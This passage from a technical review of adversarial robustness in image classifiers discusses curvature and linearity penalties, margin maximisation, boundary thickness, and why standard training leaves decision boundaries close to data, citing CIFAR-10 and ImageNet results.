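The curvature of the loss isn't the curvature of the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that reduced curvature drives the robustness gained through adversarial training. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, yet its loss curves by p(1 − p)‖w‖² in the direction of w, where p is the probability of the correct class. For w = (3, 4), that is 6.25 at the boundary. Halving the weights and the constant b reduces it to 1.56 without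 moving the boundary. A penalty on the curvature of the loss is therefore partly a penalty on steep slopes, and the experiment can't separate the effects of curvature and slope.

Other researchers have controlled curvature through a network's design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) changed the activation functions, the simple non-linear functions that each unit applies. It reports that low-curvature functions largely prevent overfitting during adversarial training, while common forms of regularisation do not. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a whole network's curvature and uses curvature to certify a distance within which the label can't change. Gradient masking can't inflate this distance, because the distance isn't measured with an attack.

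### Keeping the loss close to a straight line

Qin and colleagues penalised departures from linearity over the whole budget. For each image they define

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

This is the largest error we would make by predicting the loss from the slopes at the image. For any allowed change δ, it follows that

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ

The term with the slopes is how much the loss would change if it were linear, and γ covers the rest of the change. If both are small, no allowed change to the image can raise the loss much. The training method adds both terms to the ordinary loss.

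On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the linearity penalty reached a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for the curvature penalty. This comparison is fairer than one between published networks because the researchers used the same WideResNet design and smooth activation function for all three methods. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the linearity penalty reached 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images. The attack was also weaker than the one for CIFAR-10, because targeting all 1,000 labels in turn would have taken days.

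The method needed only two attack steps per update on ImageNet, compared with 30 for adversarial training, and cut training time from 36 hours to 7. On CIFAR-10, it reached 44.5% robust accuracy with two steps, while adversarial training with two steps reached zero. When the loss is nearly linear, a short search finds strong attacks reliably, so the network can't easily learn to resist that search while staying vulnerable to stronger ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent the sudden collapse that can occur in adversarial training with few attack steps.

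### Maximising the distance itself

Ding and colleagues tried to increase the boundary distance directly. For each correctly classified training image, their method searches for the nearest boundary point and lowers the loss there. A suitable update gives the correct class the highest score at that point, which moves the boundary farther from the image. The method stops increasing the distance once it reaches a chosen maximum. Each image therefore has its own perturbation size. Misclassified images get ordinary training.

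The CIFAR-10 network trained by margin maximisation, with a maximum of 32/255, classified 84.36% of unaltered images correctly. In the researchers' own tests, its robust accuracy was 47.18% at 8/255 and 18.91% at 16/255, compared with 46.47% and 12.33% for adversarial training with a fixed budget of 8/255. Margin maximisation did worse against smaller changes, with 64.82% at 4/255 compared with 67.73% for adversarial training.

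AutoAttack reduced accuracy under attack from 47.18% to 41.44%. One of its attacks left accuracy at 50.26% when it was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as success, and at 41.74% when it targeted nine wrong classes in turn. The untargeted searches apparently missed the nearest boundary for many images. The same problem can affect training, because the method can only push back boundary points that its search finds.

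The table gives AutoAttack's results for all three kinds of intervention on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alongside those for a widely used adversarially trained network. The designs differ in size, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy, as first reported | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
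| Curvature penalty, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Curvature penalty, WideResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Linearity penalty | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Margin maximisation | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |

Changing the geometry reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. A network with standard training scores 0% on this test, while the best network in the table still fails on nearly half of the images. Every method also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

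### Thick and thin boundaries

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, studied how quickly a network's probabilities change near the boundary. They drew a line from an image to an adversarial copy and measured the length of the segment where the original class's lead in probability was between two values, usually 0 and 0.75. The boundary thickness is the average of these lengths.

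For a linear classifier, the thickness with those values is 1.95/‖w‖. If w = (3, 4), the thickness is 0.39. Multiplying w and b by ten reduces it to 0.039 without changing any label. Thickness therefore depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the boundary, so a thin boundary isn't necessarily close to the inputs.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained without a penalty on large weights had the thinnest boundaries, and those trained with the usual penalty had thicker ones. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, produced the thickest. Accuracy on images damaged by blur, noise, simulated weather and similar faults rose in the same order. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had a smaller drop in robust accuracy from training images to test images. Yang and colleagues also report that blending images with random noise thickens the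 boundary further and makes networks more robust to attacks. Each of these changes affects much more than thickness, so these results are weaker evidence of causation than those of the curvature experiment.

Their analysis does explain why limiting the weights can prevent a tilt of the kind that Tanay and Griffin described. Let w* be the shortest weight vector among linear classifiers that give every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For any other such weight vector w, the cosine of the angle between w and w* is at least ‖w*‖/‖w‖. If w is at most twice as long as w*, its boundary can tilt by at most 60° from that of w*. A much longer w allows a tilt of nearly 90°.

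### Why robust networks are more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that robust networks are more linear than standard ones, a result they called somewhat surprising. If linearity causes adversarial images, robust networks ought to be less linear. The greater linearity also shows in how well simple attacks work. With a budget of 4/255, the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 38.0%, while a 20-step attack reduced it to 0.2%. After additional training on adversarial images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. A single step had become almost as effective as 20, as it would against a nearly linear network, but both attacks failed more often.

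A defender of the linear account can answer that, in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, steep slopes cause the weakness, and that a linear network with gentle slopes would resist attack. On this view, adversarial training makes the slopes gentler, and the greater linearity does no harm.

An experiment by Qin and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. When they removed the slope term and penalised only γ, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 51.13% to 49.38%, so nearly all of the benefit there came from penalising non-linearity. Removing the slope term mattered more on ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.3%.

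But penalising non-linearity also makes the slopes gentler. With the usual loss, Qin and colleagues proved that

| δ·∇L(x) | ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ + e) )

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation. If p is 0.9, γ is 0.05 and e is negligible, the slopes can account for a rise in the loss of at most 0.33. Reducing γ to 0.005 lowers the limit to about 0.11. The softmax loss bends whenever the logits change quickly, so it can be nearly straight around an uncertain image only if the logits' slopes are gentle. The result on CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with the defenders' answer.

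Gentle slopes at the image do not make a network robust on their own. Ding and colleagues note that penalties on the slopes at the training images had not produced strong robustness, because those slopes give too little information about the surroundings. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did find that such penalties help against iterative attacks, but a network can satisfy one by being flat at each photograph and steep a short distance away. A network that is nearly linear around each photograph cannot do this, because its slopes stay about the same throughout the budget.

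These experiments suggest a revised linear account, in which the weakness comes from slopes that, somewhere within reach of the image, are steep compared with the correct class's lead. The ratio of lead to slope determines how far away the boundary is, while linearity determines how easily an attacker can find the way to it. The penalties on curvature and non-linearity probably work by raising that ratio, because they discourage steep slopes while the ordinary loss still rewards a large lead. To test this, researchers would need to reduce curvature while holding the slopes fixed, which none of these experiments did.

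### Why ordinary training leaves the boundary close

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. This contradicts the suggestion that images of different classes are too similar for a better boundary to exist.

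If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has a boundary at least r away from every one of them. For cats and dogs, take as the score

½ · ( distance to the nearest dog − distance to the nearest cat )

This score is at least r for every cat and at most −r for every dog. Changing a picture by some distance changes its score by at most that distance, so the score can reach zero only if the picture changes by at least r. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.105, or 27 steps out of 255.

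The proof shows only that such a boundary exists for a known set of labelled images. Comparing pixels with stored examples is a poor way to recognise new cats, so a learner needs a boundary that is both far from the images and accurate on pictures it hasn't seen. Learning such a boundary can take more data than learning one that is only accurate.

Suppose each value in a class's average picture is 1 or −1, the other class has the opposite pattern, and every value has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. With 150,528 values, a linear classifier can use a single training picture as its weights and still mislabel fewer than one new picture in 10,000, because the noise largely cancels out when the classifier adds up all the values. But an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit the noise in every weight, so changing each value by about 0.125 is enough to bring a typical picture to the boundary. Using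 the average of 100 training pictures as the weights raises the required change to about 0.86, close to the maximum of 1.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that, for this kind of problem, one example can be enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, whatever the learning method. Extra data also seems to help with real photographs, although they are not bell-shaped clouds around two averages. The two highest robust accuracies that Croce and Hein measured on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 59.53% and 56.03%, came from methods that used additional training data.

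Training may also produce a close boundary when the data permit a distant one. For example, suppose one training picture has a first value of 1 and 10,000 other values of 0.01, and a second picture, from the other class, has every sign reversed. If a linear classifier starts with zero weights, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the first picture, so the weights stay proportional to that picture. The boundary is then 1.41 away from each picture in the ℓ2 norm, but only 0.02 away in the ℓ∞ norm. A classifier that used only the first value would have a boundary 1 away in both norms. Gradient descent finds the boundary that is furthest away in the ℓ2 norm, but that boundary relies on a faint pattern that an ℓ∞ attacker can easily reverse.

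For networks with a hidden layer, the preference can reduce even the ℓ2 distance. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) for two-layer ReLU networks whose training pictures are nearly perpendicular to one another. Networks of the same kind with distant boundaries exist, but gradient descent with very small steps tends towards ones that small perturbations can fool. A close boundary can therefore result from the training procedure even when neither the data nor the network's design requires it. Nobody has extended the proof to the deep networks that classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues found that faint patterns can also improve accuracy, which is another reason ordinary training can produce networks that use them.

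### When the boundary is too far away

A classifier that gives every picture the same label has no boundary, so no attack can change its answer. The CIFAR-10 network that failed to train with a budget of 24/255 came close to this. Attacks of 32/255 lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 10.9% to 8.7%, but it was no better than guessing even on unaltered images.

Less extreme networks can have the same fault. If a small change turns a 3 into something that people read as an 8, a good classifier should change its label too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits, within the size limits used in robustness tests, until people saw a different digit but the networks kept the old label. This worked on adversarially trained networks and on networks with a mathematical guarantee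 that the label would not change, because the guarantee held even when the correct label had changed. Training against ordinary adversarial images made this kind of error more common.

The budgets for MNIST are large enough to make this plausible. With ε = 0.4, an attacker can dim white ink from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so a classifier whose label never changes under such attacks has to give every digit the same label.

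The usual budgets for photographs are much smaller, but larger ones cause the same difficulty. Qin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network for a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 51.2%, compared with 72.7% for the network trained for 4/255. Its robust accuracy at 16/255 was only 6.1%. An attack on a photograph of a bobsled run erased the kerb beside the track and drew faint objects on the white background. The researchers concluded that changes of this size affect what people see, and questioned whether a network should be expected to ignore them.

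A fixed budget treats all changes of the same size alike, although a faint stroke in the right place can turn one digit into another and the same amount of static can't. Ding and colleagues' method sets a separate budget for each image but still measures changes in every direction with the same norm. When a network misses a change of class, Tramèr and colleagues trace the error to features that predict the label on standard data but persist even when the picture's meaning changes. A network that relies on those features can score well on both unaltered and attacked images from ordinary test sets, even though its boundary lies beyond the point where people see a different class.
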